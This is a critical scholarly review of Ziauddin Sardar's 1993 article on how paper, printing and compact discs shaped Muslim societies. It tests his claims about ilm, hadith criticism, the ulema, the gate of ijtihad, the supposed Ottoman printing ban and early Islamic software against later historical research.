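# Ziauddin Sardar's "Paper, printing and compact disks" (1993) on Islamic culture and media technology

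## The article's central idea, and its account of paper

"Paper, printing and compact disks" is an article by the British-Pakistani writer Ziauddin Sardar about how communication technologies have shaped Muslim societies. The journal *Media, Culture and Society* published it in 1993, in a special issue on Islam and communication edited by Philip Schlesinger and Hamid Mowlana. It is easiest to find in *Islam, Postmodernism and Other Futures*, a 2003 selection of Sardar's essays, and the quotations below come from that reprint. The reprint gives the article's date as 1992, but the journal volume it lists, volume 15, is from 1993.

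Sardar argues that Muslim societies flourished while they shared knowledge widely, and declined after religious scholars restricted it. He expected the compact disc, then a fairly new way of storing large amounts of text, to undo the restriction.

Sardar was born in Pakistan in 1951 and grew up in Britain. He studied physics and then information science at City University in London, spent five years at a university in Jeddah, Saudi Arabia, and covered the Middle East for *Nature* and *New Scientist*. His training in information science shows in the article, which treats medieval scholarship largely as a system for checking, storing and retrieving texts. He refers readers to his earlier book, *Information and the Muslim World* (1988), for a discussion of computers and satellites.

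### What Sardar means by ilm

Sardar's whole argument depends on the Arabic word *ilm*, usually translated as "knowledge", which he takes to include the duty to communicate knowledge to everyone. He writes that ilm "cannot be a monopoly of a certain class, group or sex", so a group that keeps learning to itself has misunderstood what learning is.

Sardar begins with the verses that Muslims regard as the first revelation of the Qur'an to the Prophet Muhammad. They open with a command to read, and they praise God for teaching man, by the pen, what he did not know. Sardar takes the pen to stand for any technology of communication, and what man did not know to include both future discoveries and everything that a single person could never find out alone. On this reading, research and record-keeping are religious duties. He also cites the Qur'an's instruction to put business contracts in writing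 and its use of the word ilm more than 800 times.

On this theory, Muslim history follows the changing understanding of ilm through three transformations. From the eighth century, cheap paper made it practical to share knowledge on a large scale. From about the end of the fourteenth century, the *ulema*, the scholars trained in the Islamic religious sciences, narrowed ilm to religious knowledge and later resisted printing. In the third transformation, still to come in 1993, software on compact discs would let ordinary Muslims interpret their sources without depending on the ulema.

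Much of this argument depends on the definition of ilm, which is weaker than it looks. The figure of 800 is right only if one counts every word formed from the Arabic root for knowing, including verbs; the noun ilm itself occurs about a hundred times. Sardar also cites the historian Franz Rosenthal, who collected more than 500 definitions of knowledge from the classical period of Islam. This is good evidence that medieval Muslims cared about ilm, but rather poor evidence that they agreed on what it was, let alone that it belonged to everybody. Sardar partly concedes the point when he says that ilm permeates Muslim behaviour or, nowadays, "should permeate" it. His thesis is partly a history and partly a view of what Islam requires, and historical evidence can test only the history.

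### How scholars checked hadith

The early Muslim community had an information problem. The Qur'an was short enough to fit into one volume, but the *hadith*, reports of what the Prophet said, did or approved, were numerous and survived in people's memories and scattered notes.

Scholars answered with the *isnad*, the chain of named transmitters that supports a hadith, in the form "A said that B said that C said that the Prophet said such and such." They could check each link by asking whether B and C were alive at the same time and could have met, and whether B was honest or had a sectarian reason to invent the report. To do this they compiled biographies of the transmitters, which grew into a discipline of its own. They also asked whether the wording sounded like the Prophet, agreed with the Qur'an and made sense. A report with an unbroken chain of reliable transmitters counted as *sahih*,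 authentic. If one link was weak but another person confirmed the report, it was *hasan*, agreeable. A gap in the chain or a poor authority made a report *daeef*, weak.

Sardar calls this method "the intellectual basis for the management of information in Muslim civilisation". He thinks it also taught scholars the critical judgement they later applied to translations from Greek, Persian and Sanskrit. The comparison has some merit, since an isnad helps authenticate a saying much as a record of past owners helps authenticate a painting. But he gives no example of anyone treating a Greek book this way, and it is hard to see how they could have, because a medical treatise by Galen came with no chain of witnesses.

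Sardar also writes as an admirer of hadith criticism. The one work he cites on it is by M. M. Azmi, who spent much of his career answering the legal historian Joseph Schacht. Schacht had argued in 1950 that later generations constructed many of the chains of transmission. Sardar does not mention this dispute, and he says little about why the method arose. *Knowledge Disembodied* (Omran, 2020), a study of media and Islamic learning from paper to the internet, traces the isnad partly to the sectarian divisions of early Islam, before paper arrived.

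Some of the figures are wrong. Sardar says that al-Bukhari, the ninth-century compiler whose collection most Sunni Muslims rank first among the hadith books, gathered "a reported six million hadith" and accepted 7,275. The traditional figure for those he gathered is 600,000. For Muslim ibn al-Hajjaj, the other great compiler of the period, Sardar gives over three million where tradition gives 300,000, so both figures seem to have gained an extra zero. Even the traditional numbers are slightly misleading. Compilers counted chains of transmitters, so one saying with twenty chains counted as twenty hadith, and al-Bukhari reportedly left out many sound reports to keep the book to a reasonable length. The gap between what he collected and what he accepted therefore doesn't show how much forgery he found. Sardar also says that a *mursal* hadith lacks several transmitters and a *mudal* hadith lacks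 one, which is close to the reverse of the usual meaning.

### Talas, rags and the Baghdad mill

Parchment was expensive, and papyrus was hard to get outside Egypt. Paper solved both problems, and Sardar describes how Muslims learned to make it from Chinese prisoners and then improved the method. In 751 Muslim forces fought a Chinese army at Talas, in present-day Kyrgyzstan, and captured professional papermakers among their prisoners, who then practised their craft in Samarkand. The Chinese method used mulberry bark, which was scarce in Muslim lands. Muslim craftsmen replaced it with linen and cotton rags, softened the rags with quicklime, pounded them with trip-hammers, and drained the pulp on a bamboo mould that released each sheet while it was still wet. They coated the paper with wheat starch to give it a surface suitable for ink. Baghdad had its first mill in 793, under the caliph Harun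 al-Rashid, and within a few decades the vizier Jafar ibn Yahya had moved government offices from parchment to paper. Mills later opened from Damascus to Fez, and then in Sicily and Spain. By the eleventh century, according to a Persian traveller, Cairo's grocers were wrapping vegetables in paper.

Sardar's outline is sound from Baghdad onwards. Omran differs only in small ways, taking a date of 794–95 from the medieval geographer Yaqut al-Hamawi and crediting the change in government offices to Jafar's brother al-Fadl. There is no real disagreement about paper's importance. Omran quotes Jonathan Bloom, whose *Paper Before Print* (2001) is the standard history, as writing that paper had "a transformative effect on medieval Islamic civilization".

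The story of papermakers captured at the battle of Talas comes from al-Thaalibi, who wrote in the eleventh century, more than two hundred years after the battle. Toorawa, a Yale scholar of Arabic literature, calls it "likely romanticized" in *Recreations of the mind*, an essay about paper. One of the prisoners, a travel writer named Du Huan, left an account that mentions weavers and metalsmiths among the captives. Toorawa allows that there may have been papermakers as well, but that is a guess. Omran repeats the story and cites Bloom for it, although Bloom doubts it. Elsewhere in the same article, Omran says that Muslim merchants discovered paper in China. Another explanation fits the evidence better. Buddhist monks had carried papermaking into Central Asia long before the battle, and Arab officials came across it there after they conquered the region.

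If that is right, the first invention on Sardar's list also predates the Arabs' arrival in Central Asia. Mulberry did not grow in the dry climate there, and papermakers were already using rags. Some of the other items are also wrong. Bamboo was not available in the Islamic heartlands, where mould screens seem to have been made of stiffened plant fibre and horsehair. Sardar says that waterwheels were "invented in 1151 in Jativa", a papermaking town in Muslim Spain, but the Chinese were using them to pound raw materials by the third century, and the Romans had watermills all over their empire. Papermakers did size paper with starch, and they needed to, because a reed pen catches on untreated paper and the ink soaks in.

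Who wanted rag paper matters more for the argument than who invented it. Sardar attributes the growth of Muslim learning to an "inner urge 'to know'". The early heavy users of paper, though, were officials. It was cheap, and nobody could scrape a figure off it without leaving a trace, which made it useful for records of land or debts. The historian Hugh Kennedy, whom Omran quotes, similarly argues that literacy spread because reading and writing Arabic gave people access to jobs and sometimes to power. None of this rules out religious motives, and the same person could easily have had both. But a growing bureaucracy probably explains Baghdad's paper mill in the 790s better than the concept of ilm does.

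### How an author published a book

Paper created the trade of the *warraqeen* (from *waraq*, a leaf or sheet), the paper sellers, copyists and booksellers of the medieval Muslim world. One man might do all three jobs. Toorawa confirms that the word first referred to papermakers and later came to include the others, and that Baghdad's book market had as many as a hundred shops by the ninth century. The essayist al-Jahiz used to rent these shops overnight to read their stock.

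The best part of Sardar's account is his description of how books were published. A scholar in tenth-century Baghdad who had a book ready would announce it publicly and come to an arrangement with one or two warraqeen. He then went to a mosque or a well-known bookshop at a fixed hour each day and dictated the book, sometimes for months. Anyone could come and listen, but he usually insisted that only the appointed warraqeen write the text down. He corrected their finished manuscript, and once he approved it, other copyists could work from this master copy. The author also granted an *ijaza*, a permission certifying the copy as authorised, without which a manuscript had little value. Sardar says the author received a royalty by agreement with the warraqeen. He dates the oldest surviving Arabic manuscript published by this method to 874.

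Omran describes much the same procedure but adds two details. Copyists compared the new copy with the original, a step called *muqabala*, or read it aloud to the author, who then gave the ijaza. At large gatherings, an assistant repeated the scholar's words so that those at the back could hear. Omran also says that some students in the crowd were writing, which fits poorly with Sardar's claim that authors normally reserved this for the appointed copyists. The agreement between the two accounts is slightly weaker evidence than it seems, because both draw on Johannes Pedersen's *The Arabic Book*. Omran does not mention royalties, so that part of the account rests on Sardar alone.

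Sardar says these customs ensured that books "were available to all those who desired them", but his own figures are evidence against this. He reckons that a copyist could finish a manuscript of about a hundred pages in a day, and that the *Kitab al-Aghani*, a famous compendium of poems and stories, filled 5,000 leaves. If the leaves were written on both sides, each copy would have taken about a hundred days. Short books would have been far cheaper, and some owners were generous. Toorawa mentions Ibn al-Munajjim, a ninth-century courtier who gave visitors to his library free paper. Still, Omran identifies institutions of religious education as the main consumers of books, and warns against imagining that manuscripts were ever as common as printed books later became. Readers in Baghdad were much better off than readers in Christian Europe, who still depended on parchment, but they did not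 have universal access to books.

The article's most obvious errors are in its passage on libraries. Sardar says Harun al-Rashid founded the House of Wisdom, Baghdad's library, in 830, three pages after giving the caliph's death as 809. The 830 date would fit Harun's son al-Mamun, who ruled from 813 to 833. Sardar also gives two dates for the philosopher al-Kindi's death, 807 and 866, of which the second is about right. Earlier in the article, he cites verse 282 of the ninth chapter of the Qur'an, which has only 129 verses; the passage on writing down contracts is in the second chapter. These mistakes don't affect the argument, but it would be unwise to rely on the article's dates without checking them.

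### Distrust of books from the start

A more serious problem is that Sardar dates the ulema's worry about the written word some six hundred years too late. He says it began near the end of the fourteenth century, once books had multiplied enough to threaten the scholars' authority. But Omran quotes Said ibn Abd al-Aziz al-Tanukhi, who died in 783, telling students not to seek knowledge from a *suhufi*, a person who had learned from written pages alone, and not to learn the Qur'an from someone who had memorised it without a teacher. Ibn Sirin, an even earlier scholar, said that knowledge is part of faith, so people should consider carefully from whom they take it.

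Omran connects such warnings with the novelty of books in mass circulation. The dates do not fit this very well, since Al-Tanukhi died about ten years before Baghdad had a paper mill and Ibn Sirin died in the 720s. They probably objected to unsupervised reading, whatever the text was written on. Their reasons were practical as well as religious. Early Arabic writing often left out the vowels and even the dots that distinguish some consonants, so someone reading alone could easily misread a word.

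Some people distrusted paper itself. According to Omran, scholars accustomed to oral teaching thought it was open to manipulation, and copyists at first kept writing the Qur'an on parchment. Jews and Christians did the same with their scriptures. As late as 1118, a Byzantine convent kept the original of its charter on parchment and used paper for the copies. The distrust faded, and it looks like ordinary caution about a new material.

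Sardar could reply that advising students to find a good teacher is very different from claiming a monopoly, since al-Tanukhi did not try to limit who could study or own a book. That is fair, but it makes the later change one of degree, whereas the article describes two "diametrically opposing" views of ilm. The isnad and the ijaza, the customs Sardar most admires, also rest on the same principle as al-Tanukhi's warning, that a text is only as good as the person it came from. Sardar values the ijaza as a check against fraud, while Omran describes it as gatekeeping, and both descriptions are accurate. Omran also thinks the oral isnad ended as books spread and people relied on them instead. If so, paper undermined the method that Sardar treats as the foundation of the whole book culture.

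The paper industry declined for reasons that have little to do with ilm. Italian mills had stronger streams and better moulds, and they undersold their Arab competitors. In Egypt the linen trade shrank after the Black Death, which reduced the supply of rags for making paper. By 1409 nobody was making paper in Tlemcen, in what is now Algeria, and Muslims there had to write on European sheets whose watermarks often included a cross or a living creature. Some of them asked whether this was allowed. The jurist Ibn Marzuq replied with a long *fatwa*, a scholar's non-binding answer to a question of religious law. He ruled that they could use the paper, because Arabic writing made the offending designs invisible and writing God's name over them replaced falsehood with truth. One fatwa cannot show how the ulema behaved as a body, but in this one a scholar defended writing on European paper just after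 the time when, in Sardar's account, the ulema turned against the written word.

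## Did religious scholars close off interpretation and block printing?

Sardar blames the ulema (religious scholars) for the second transformation, in which Muslims stopped interpreting their sources and then rejected the printing press. In his account, by the time of the historian Ibn Khaldun, who died in 1406, there were so many books that most readers would never meet a book's author and had nobody to correct their misunderstandings. Sardar accepts that the ulema had some reason to fear wild interpretations of the Qur'an, but he thinks they were more afraid of losing their authority over rulers and the public.

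They responded, he says, by shrinking ilm from all knowledge to religious knowledge. When the Qur'an asks whether those who know and those who do not are equal, they took the verse as praise for people like themselves. They then reserved *ijtihad*, independent reasoning from the sources to a new ruling or interpretation, for anyone who met four conditions:

1. complete knowledge of Arabic literature and of the Qur'an's commands, including how these relate to each other and to the Prophet's example;
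2. the whole Qur'an by heart, with the classical jurists' interpretation of every verse;
3. perfect knowledge of the hadith, with at least 3,000 memorised along with their chains of transmitters;
4. profound knowledge of Islamic law, including the judgements of the early jurists.

Hardly anyone could do all this, so "the gates of ijtihad" closed. Muslims were left with *taqlid*, following the rulings of earlier jurists, which Sardar calls blind imitation. *Fiqh*, or Islamic jurisprudence, is the body of jurists' legal rulings and reasoning. An "ocean of fiqh" now lay between believers and their texts, and only the ulema could navigate it.

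Sardar gives no reference for the four conditions, and his dates vary. He says the ulema's first response took a hundred years, but that Muslim culture came to rest on fiqh alone only by the end of the seventeenth century, three hundred years after his story starts. Two pages later he says the ulema undid the old culture "within a century", partly by forbidding printing, though by his own account they resisted printing for nearly three centuries. On the last page he says Muslims gave up interpreting their scripture "over five centuries ago", which means before 1500. He may mean, though he doesn't say so, that the idea of ilm narrowed quickly and the effects followed slowly.

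### Hallaq and the gate of ijtihad

The idea that the gate of interpretation had closed was standard long before Sardar used it. Joseph Schacht, the legal historian who doubted the chains of transmission, dated the closing to about 900. Muslim reformers gave similar accounts of decline. Taha al 'Alwani, who headed an Islamic research institute in Virginia, described legal study sinking into commentaries on a few textbooks, and then commentaries on those commentaries. Sardar dates the closing five centuries later than Schacht. His argument depends on the later date, because Baghdad's booksellers were thriving in 900, and if the gate had closed then, most of his golden age of shared knowledge would have come afterward.

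Hallaq (1984), in *Was the Gate of Ijtihad Closed?*, argued that the gate was never closed. He went through the legal literature century by century and found jurists practising ijtihad at nearly all times. He found no mention of a closed gate before about 1100. Around then, a jurist in Baghdad asked his colleague Ibn Aqil where the people capable of ijtihad had gone. Ibn Aqil replied that the man's own school required such a person to certify judges' rulings, so if he thought current rulings were valid, at least one must exist. Jurists disagreed about this for centuries without reaching a consensus. The Yemeni jurist al-Shawkani (d. 1839) thought the idea of a consensus absurd, because only those capable of ijtihad count towards one, and they could hardly have agreed that none of them existed.

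The conditions in the legal manuals were also much milder than those Sardar describes. Al-Ghazali, who died in 1111, required a jurist to know the 500 verses relevant to law, but not by heart. For hadith, a reliable copy of one standard collection was enough if the jurist could find things in it. Al-Ghazali therefore already let jurists look things up, which bears on Sardar's later plan to meet the conditions with software. Someone who wanted to rule on a single question of divorce needed only the material relevant to it and the methods of legal reasoning. Some jurists asked for more, but Hallaq found no significant departure from al-Ghazali's standard. In the fifteenth century, when Sardar says the ulema were demanding the "almost superhuman", Ibn al-Humam and Ibn Amir al-Hajj reduced the number of hadith required to 1,200.

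The claim that the ulema created fiqh to keep their hold on society is even harder to defend. Al-Shaybani, whose books are among the foundations of the Hanafi school of law, died in about 804, roughly a decade after Baghdad got its first paper mill. Fiqh developed alongside the book trade. By about 1000, according to Hallaq, jurists had tacitly agreed that nobody should found a new school. They went on producing new rulings but credited them to the founder of their own school, which protected them from criticism. This did narrow interpretation, but it happened four centuries before Sardar's date, while the book culture he admires was flourishing. A weaker version of his claim may be defensible, namely that Muslims later came to treat an old body of human reasoning as if it were sacred.

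Later scholars have mostly moved towards Hallaq's view. In a 1992 conference paper, *The Closing of the Door of Ijtihad*, Vogel called the closed door an "exaggerated idea" that had discouraged people from studying how courts applied the law. *A Critical Analysis of the Schacht's Argument and Contemporary Debates* places W. Montgomery Watt and Bernard Weiss between Schacht and Hallaq.

Hallaq's evidence supports Sardar more than Hallaq's title suggests. Support for taqlid was growing by the end of the fourteenth century. When the Egyptian scholar al-Suyuti, who died in 1505, claimed the right to practise ijtihad, many of his contemporaries rejected the claim, although his habit of calling opponents fools probably contributed. After him the number of recognised practitioners fell sharply. Jurists had once sorted themselves into three ranks, but by the sixteenth century there were seven, the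 lowest for people who could not tell "the thin and the fat" apart. Al-Shawkani complained that anyone who openly claimed ijtihad met with resistance and even public defamation. There was therefore a kind of closure in the period Sardar picked, but it changed what jurists could safely claim more than what they did. For example, sixteenth-century Ottoman jurists still had to decide whether a charitable endowment could consist of cash, which looked a lot like lending at interest. They revived a forgotten minority opinion and defended it by analogy, which Hallaq regards as ijtihad under another name.

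Evidence that the spread of books caused the change is missing. Al-Shawkani argued almost the reverse, that later jurists found ijtihad easier because they had well-organised manuals that their predecessors had lacked. The ulema also failed to keep reading to themselves. Reese (2022), in *Manuscript and Print in the Islamic Tradition*, draws on Nir Shafir's research into cheap handwritten pamphlets, which circulated in Ottoman cities from the mid-seventeenth century in their hundreds and perhaps thousands. People read them outside the *madrasa*, the religious college, and used them in arguments about coffee, tobacco and religious practice. One Damascus scholar, Abd al-Ghani al-Nabulusi, wrote more than two hundred. In the next century a barber in the same city wrote a chronicle of his times. Many of the pamphlets were about religious law, so they fit Sardar's picture of a culture preoccupied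 with fiqh, but not his picture of a closed one.

The wider decline of learning is also disputed. Clarence Smith's *Science and technology in early modern Islam, c.1450-c.1850* treats the old story of an Islamic dark age beginning around 1100 as contested. Sardar does not count scientific books or scholars before and after 1400, so it is difficult to say how far ilm narrowed in practice.

### The missing ban on printing

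Sardar says that the ulema then kept printing presses out of Muslim countries for nearly three centuries. According to him, they thought it irreverent to reproduce the word of God by machine, and they believed a student could understand a text only by reading it aloud, phrase by phrase, with someone who had already mastered it. Under Suleyman the Magnificent, who reigned from 1520 to 1566, they supposedly succeeded in forbidding printing, particularly of Islamic books. Sardar cites the historian Marshall Hodgson for the ban.

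Schwartz (2017) tried to trace the story to its origin in *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?*, and Ann Blair (2023) recounts the search in *Contribution to the MEBB session in tribute to Kathryn Schwartz*. Historians had mentioned four bans, but Schwartz found evidence of only two decrees about printing, both favourable. In 1588 Murad III ordered his subjects not to obstruct Europeans selling Arabic books in the empire, and in 1727 Ahmed III authorised a press in Istanbul. The rumour of a ban began with the French traveller André Thevet, who wrote in 1584 that Bayezid II and Selim I had forbidden printed books on pain of death. Thevet knew no Arabic and offered no evidence. Neither sultan is Suleyman, the one named in Sardar's version. A century later Luigi Marsigli, an Italian count who had lived among Ottoman soldiers as a prisoner of war, denied that any prohibition existed.

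There could still have been strong disapproval without a ban. *Printing banned by Islam?* (Pearse, 2009) quotes Ogier de Busbecq, the Habsburg ambassador to Suleyman, who reported that the Turks thought their scriptures "would no longer be scriptures if they were printed". This is very close to the first objection on Sardar's list and comes from the right reign, but it is one foreigner's account of other people's beliefs. Medieval Muslims had printed paper amulets from carved blocks, many with verses from the Qur'an, so the feeling was not universal.

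The 1727 press belonged to Ibrahim Müteferrika, a convert to Islam. The empire's chief religious authority, Abdullah Efendi, issued a fatwa in its favour, saying that printing offered "great advantages". But Başaran (2023) explains in *Reconsidering the Role of Ulema and Scribal Actors in the Ottoman Transition* that the fatwa excluded books on Islamic law, Qur'anic exegesis, hadith and theology. The ulema's authority rested on these subjects, and their exclusion is probably the best evidence Sardar could have cited. Reese therefore goes too far in concluding from the fatwa that Ottoman religious authorities had no hostility to print for religious or any other reasons.

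But the ulema were also running the press. The fatwa appointed three judges to check the texts and a Sufi sheikh to oversee the proofreading. After Müteferrika died in 1747, two of the empire's chief judges revived the business. When the state set up a new Imperial Press in 1797, its first director was a madrasa professor. This is hard to reconcile with the claim in Robinson's *Technology and Religious Change* (1993) that opposition forced Müteferrika's press to close.

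Permission from the sultan and the chief religious authority was evidently not enough to create a printing industry. In *The Arabic Print Revolution*, Ayalon writes that Müteferrika worked in an environment "not ready for him", and that printing in the Turkish- and Arabic-speaking parts of the empire began in earnest only in the nineteenth century.

### Other reasons for the delay

The delay was indeed long. Jewish refugees from Spain were printing in Istanbul by 1493, more than two centuries before Müteferrika. *Did the Ottomans Print Arabic-Script Texts Before the 18th Century?* (2025) describes a small exception, poll-tax receipts printed from blocks in the 1690s. Either the government ordered them or forgers made them.

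In the same year as Sardar's article, Robinson, a historian of Muslim South Asia, offered the explanation that printing "attacked the very heart of Islamic systems for the transmission of knowledge". Muslims received the Qur'an as something to recite, and they modelled the rest of their education on it. A pupil read a book back to a teacher, who had read it back to another teacher, and so on to the author, and the pupil's ijaza listed all the names. A printed book could reach someone who had no teacher. Oral transmission mattered so much that Egyptian scholars preparing a standard edition of the Qur'an in the 1920s worked from the traditions of recitation and not from old manuscripts.

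This is much the same as the second objection on Sardar's list, but Robinson treats it as a sincere theory of knowledge, while Sardar sees scholars protecting their power. Their agreement is weaker support than it looks, because both rely on Ibn Khaldun and on Timothy Mitchell's *Colonising Egypt*. Robinson also called the explanation his "own feeling" about a question that nobody had seriously studied. An obvious difficulty with it is that a handwritten pamphlet could reach someone without a teacher as easily as a printed one, and Muslims produced plenty of handwritten pamphlets.

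Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin (2010), in *The Political Economy of Mass Printing*, ask why the Ottomans adopted new military technology quickly but took almost three centuries to sanction printing in their own language. They argue that sultans depended on religious authorities for legitimacy, and that mass printing threatened to weaken those authorities while better guns did not. This is the closest modern account to Sardar's argument, but it makes the sultan the decision-maker, and he could hold back printing through regulation or simple neglect without any clerical campaign.

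The Wilson Quarterly's *The Islamic Word* mentions that Istanbul's copyists, who may have numbered as many as 90,000, protested that printing might destroy their livelihoods. That number is suspiciously large for one city. Robinson also asks why Muslim scribes should have had more influence than Christian ones, who failed to stop Gutenberg.

The Arabic script may be a better explanation than any of these. Most Arabic letters change shape according to their position in a word, so a printer needs far more pieces of type than for Latin script, and the early results were often ugly. Two contributors to Reese's volume, Titus Nemeth and J.R. Osborn, argue that such technical and aesthetic problems made print unattractive to people who understood its benefits. Robinson dismisses the technical problem because Europeans had already printed books in Arabic type. But he also notes that Indian Muslims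 in the nineteenth century mostly used lithography, which prints from a stone and can reproduce a scribe's handwriting exactly. Lithography was invented in the 1790s, and Muslims in India were printing by the 1820s. Colonial rule arrived in the same period, so the timing doesn't show whether lithography or colonial rule led them to print. Still, a group that objected to all mechanical copying would have had no reason to prefer lithography to type.

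### Presses in Egypt and India

Sardar's Egyptian evidence begins in 1798 with the historian al-Jabarti, who received Napoleon's printed proclamation, copied it out by hand and listed its grammatical mistakes. Sardar counts this as animosity towards printing. It seems more likely that al-Jabarti objected to the bad Arabic, which he would presumably have disliked in manuscript too. Sardar then credits Napoleon with the first press in the Middle East, but later in the same paragraph mentions earlier Christian printing on Mount Lebanon.

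Sardar also says that the Egyptian government's own press served only military instruction, that the authorities prosecuted and exiled private printers, and that the presses decayed in the 1850s before closing in 1861. This leaves out most of what happened. The government press at Bulaq, a district of Cairo, dates from the early 1820s. In *Meaningful Mediums*, Schwartz describes Cairo as the first Ottoman city with a sustained print culture and dates its for-profit private presses from the 1850s, the same decade in which Sardar says printing declined. Başaran, summarising the same research, says that the government press took nearly all its staff and materials from the manuscript trade. And if the Egyptian state did restrict private printers, that was the state's decision, so it is odd evidence against the ulema.

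Sardar is wrong about India. He says missionaries in Bengal ran the only presses in operation until the end of the nineteenth century. According to Robinson, Muslim reformers were printing tracts by the 1820s, and Muslim newspapers appeared in the 1830s. By the 1870s editions of the Qur'an were selling in the tens of thousands, and in the last thirty years of the century publishers started more than seven hundred Urdu newspapers and magazines. The largest business of this kind belonged to a Hindu, Munshi Nawal Kishore, who opened a press in Lucknow in 1858. By 1900 it had published more than 5,000 titles, over 2,000 of them in Urdu, Persian or Arabic, including the Qur'an and works of hadith.

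The ulema led much of this. The Firangi Mahal family, one of the great scholarly dynasties of north India, published Islamic texts and some of the first Urdu newspapers. Deoband, home of the most important seminary in the region, became a town of bookshops. These scholars had lost the protection of Muslim rulers, and they feared both Christian missionaries and the pull of Hinduism on Muslims whose ancestors had converted from it. They hoped that ordinary believers who knew their religion better would hold on to it. They also remembered when books were scarce. One recalled that the Delhi of his youth had eighteen copies of al-Bukhari's collection, which their owners had split into parts so that more students could use them.

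Başaran notes that in Morocco, too, the ulema worked as editors and publishers. But she also cites the historian Reinhard Schulze, who found that between 1803 and 1850 Islamic scholars kept their monopoly over book production and decided which manuscripts went to the printer. Ashraf Ali Thanawi, who wrote a very popular guide for Muslim women, told his readers to show every book to a scholar before reading it, adding "without a scholar do nothing at all". Sardar was right that many of the ulema wanted to control what people read, but by the nineteenth century they were using printing presses to do it.

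They did not keep control for long. Robinson argues that once anyone who could read Urdu could buy the classics in translation, a scholar's ijaza counted for less, and people with no religious training began to speak for Islam. Sayyid Ahmad Khan, largely self-taught, used print to develop a theology compatible with modern science. Abul Ala Maududi, who had not attended a madrasa either, also used print to argue that rightly guided Muslims must take over the modern state and enforce religious law.

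### Could printing have changed Muslim society by itself?

In a passage that Sardar quotes with apparent approval, Hodgson says that a free press might have strengthened the wider Ottoman culture against religious restrictions, but that printing in itself "could not have led to any fundamental transformation", any more than it had in China. Yet a few pages later, Sardar expects compact discs to remake Islamic culture.

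Sardar's account of the third transformation also conflicts with his account of the two historical ones, in which ideas come first. Muslims already believed in sharing knowledge when paper arrived, so they used paper to spread it. The ulema rejected printing because they had already narrowed the concept of ilm. In the third transformation, the technology comes first and changes the idea. Sardar could answer that a press only copies a text, while his software would help the reader reason about it. That may be a real difference if such software works, but it would not determine who uses the software or what conclusions they want from it.

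The Indian evidence suggests that these things matter a great deal. Robinson says that print in India "did not act as an independent variable", because it arrived amid a religious revival, British rule and a minority's fear for its future. Print helped Sayyid Ahmad Khan, but it gave equal help to Maududi, who wanted a state built on religious law, which Sardar rejected. It also did little directly for people who couldn't read, who in the early 1990s were still most of the population in India and Bangladesh. Anyone predicting that a technology will open up interpretation therefore has to explain who already wants to interpret and why they haven't managed it so far. Sardar's answer is that educated Muslims were already challenging the ulema and lacked only the time and training to search the classical texts. If he is right, the compact disc would speed up a change that was already under way.

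## Searchable texts and the authority of scholars, 1993 to 2022

Sardar believed that computers had already begun to weaken the ulema. He thought they held power because they were human "data banks" who could quote the Qur'an, the hadith and the classical jurists on almost any subject and so silence anyone who disagreed. With a computer, ordinary Muslims could search the same texts and check the quotations. He reported that the Qur'an and al-Bukhari's hadith collection were readily available on floppy disks, and that people with no religious training were now confronting the ulema with exact citations.

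The ulema had quickly objected that a searchable text doesn't teach anyone how to interpret it. Sardar accepted this, so he also wanted an expert system, a program that would guide the user's reasoning. But his claim about databases could be true without the expert system, and it is easier to test because Muslims have had searchable texts for more than thirty years.

### The first packages

Sardar names four packages as the most popular. The Islamic Computing Centre in London made a database of the Qur'an and hadith, and Institute Alif in Paris made a multilingual one that added Islamic history. ISL Software of San Antonio, Texas, produced *The Alim*, and Sound Vision of Chicago produced *Al-Qari*. He says personal computers were already widespread in Malaysia, Pakistan and Egypt, but all four producers were in Europe or the United States.

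Floppy disks held at most about 1.4 megabytes, and early computers struggled to display Arabic. Mandaville (1998), in *Reimagining the Umma*, a doctoral thesis on Muslim politics across national borders, explains that this long limited software to the best-known texts, those already available in English or another European language. Graphical screens later made Arabic easier to display, and a CD-ROM could hold 650 megabytes. By 1998 *The Alim* and two similar products held the Qur'an, hadith, legal works from all four Sunni schools, biographies of the Prophet and his Companions, and newer writing by authors such as Maududi. Users could search everything together and follow cross-references between texts. Buyers who wanted to avoid the ulema's interpretations were therefore also getting those of Maududi, whose idea of a religious state Sardar opposed.

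### Two enthusiasts in London

Sardar gives no example of a layman using one of these packages to win an argument with a scholar. Mandaville at least interviewed two enthusiasts who worked with them, in London in the summer of 1998, and they disagreed about what the software was for.

Abdul Kadir Barkatulla ran the Islamic Computing Centre, the first producer on Sardar's list. He was an alim, a hadith specialist who had turned to computers to keep track of thousands of references. He thought the discs would be most useful to Muslims who lived far from any scholar, as many in the West did. He also liked that preachers would have to double-check their sources, because the congregation could look them up. But he said the software was only for working with rulings that jurists had already "cooked", and that a new ruling still required formal training. He added that many of the ulema feared that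 people who depended on such "gadgets" would become worse at thinking for themselves.

Saad al-Faqih, the leader of a Saudi opposition group, went much further. He believed that an average Muslim with a CD-ROM and a basic understanding of Islamic method could now revolutionise the religion. He admitted that he had no scholarly training, but said the software let him answer a request for a fatwa almost as a scholar would.

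Barkatulla's position protected his own profession. Al-Faqih's group attacked the Saudi monarchy on religious grounds, so he had good reason to want fatwas that did not depend on the kingdom's official scholars. His claim that his fatwa came out very close to a scholar's shows at most that a layman could reproduce existing opinion, which is roughly what Barkatulla said the software was for. A different fatwa that other Muslims accepted would have been better evidence for Sardar.

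The ulema also adopted the technology. In *Digital Islam*, a short article from the same research, Mandaville (1999) describes something like a "race to digitize Islam" among centres of learning. According to Barkatulla, old institutions such as al-Azhar in Cairo and the seminaries of Qom in Iran ignored computers for about ten years, until newer Islamic universities built information systems and forced them to follow. A centre in Qom then digitized several thousand texts, both Sunni and Shia. Sunni institutions tended to ignore Shia books, but the Shia centres wanted Sunni customers. Malaysia, usually thought of as marginal to the Muslim world, also invested heavily. Someone looking online for formal religious training in 1999 was more likely to find Malaysia's International Islamic University than the famous schools of Cairo or Medina. The race therefore changed which scholars people could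 find, and it also gave laymen new tools.

### From discs to free libraries

Websites gradually replaced the discs. Omran describes companies in the Gulf and Iran selling searchable classics on CD in the 1990s and early 2000s. A site named al-Warraq, after the medieval booksellers, then put such texts online, and other sites later offered scanned books and large free libraries.

The best known of these libraries is al-Maktaba al-Shamila, "the comprehensive library". According to KITAB, a research project on Arabic texts, its developer, Nafi, released it in January 2006 after a dispute over material from a commercial rival, al-Turath, in which each side accused the other of piracy. To avoid al-Turath's material, he used about 1,800 books from free websites and internet forums. The program was free, but most of its page numbers matched no published edition. Readers could find a hadith in seconds,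 but they had less help in judging its isnad because the program had lost a tool for identifying transmitters that relied on al-Turath's data.

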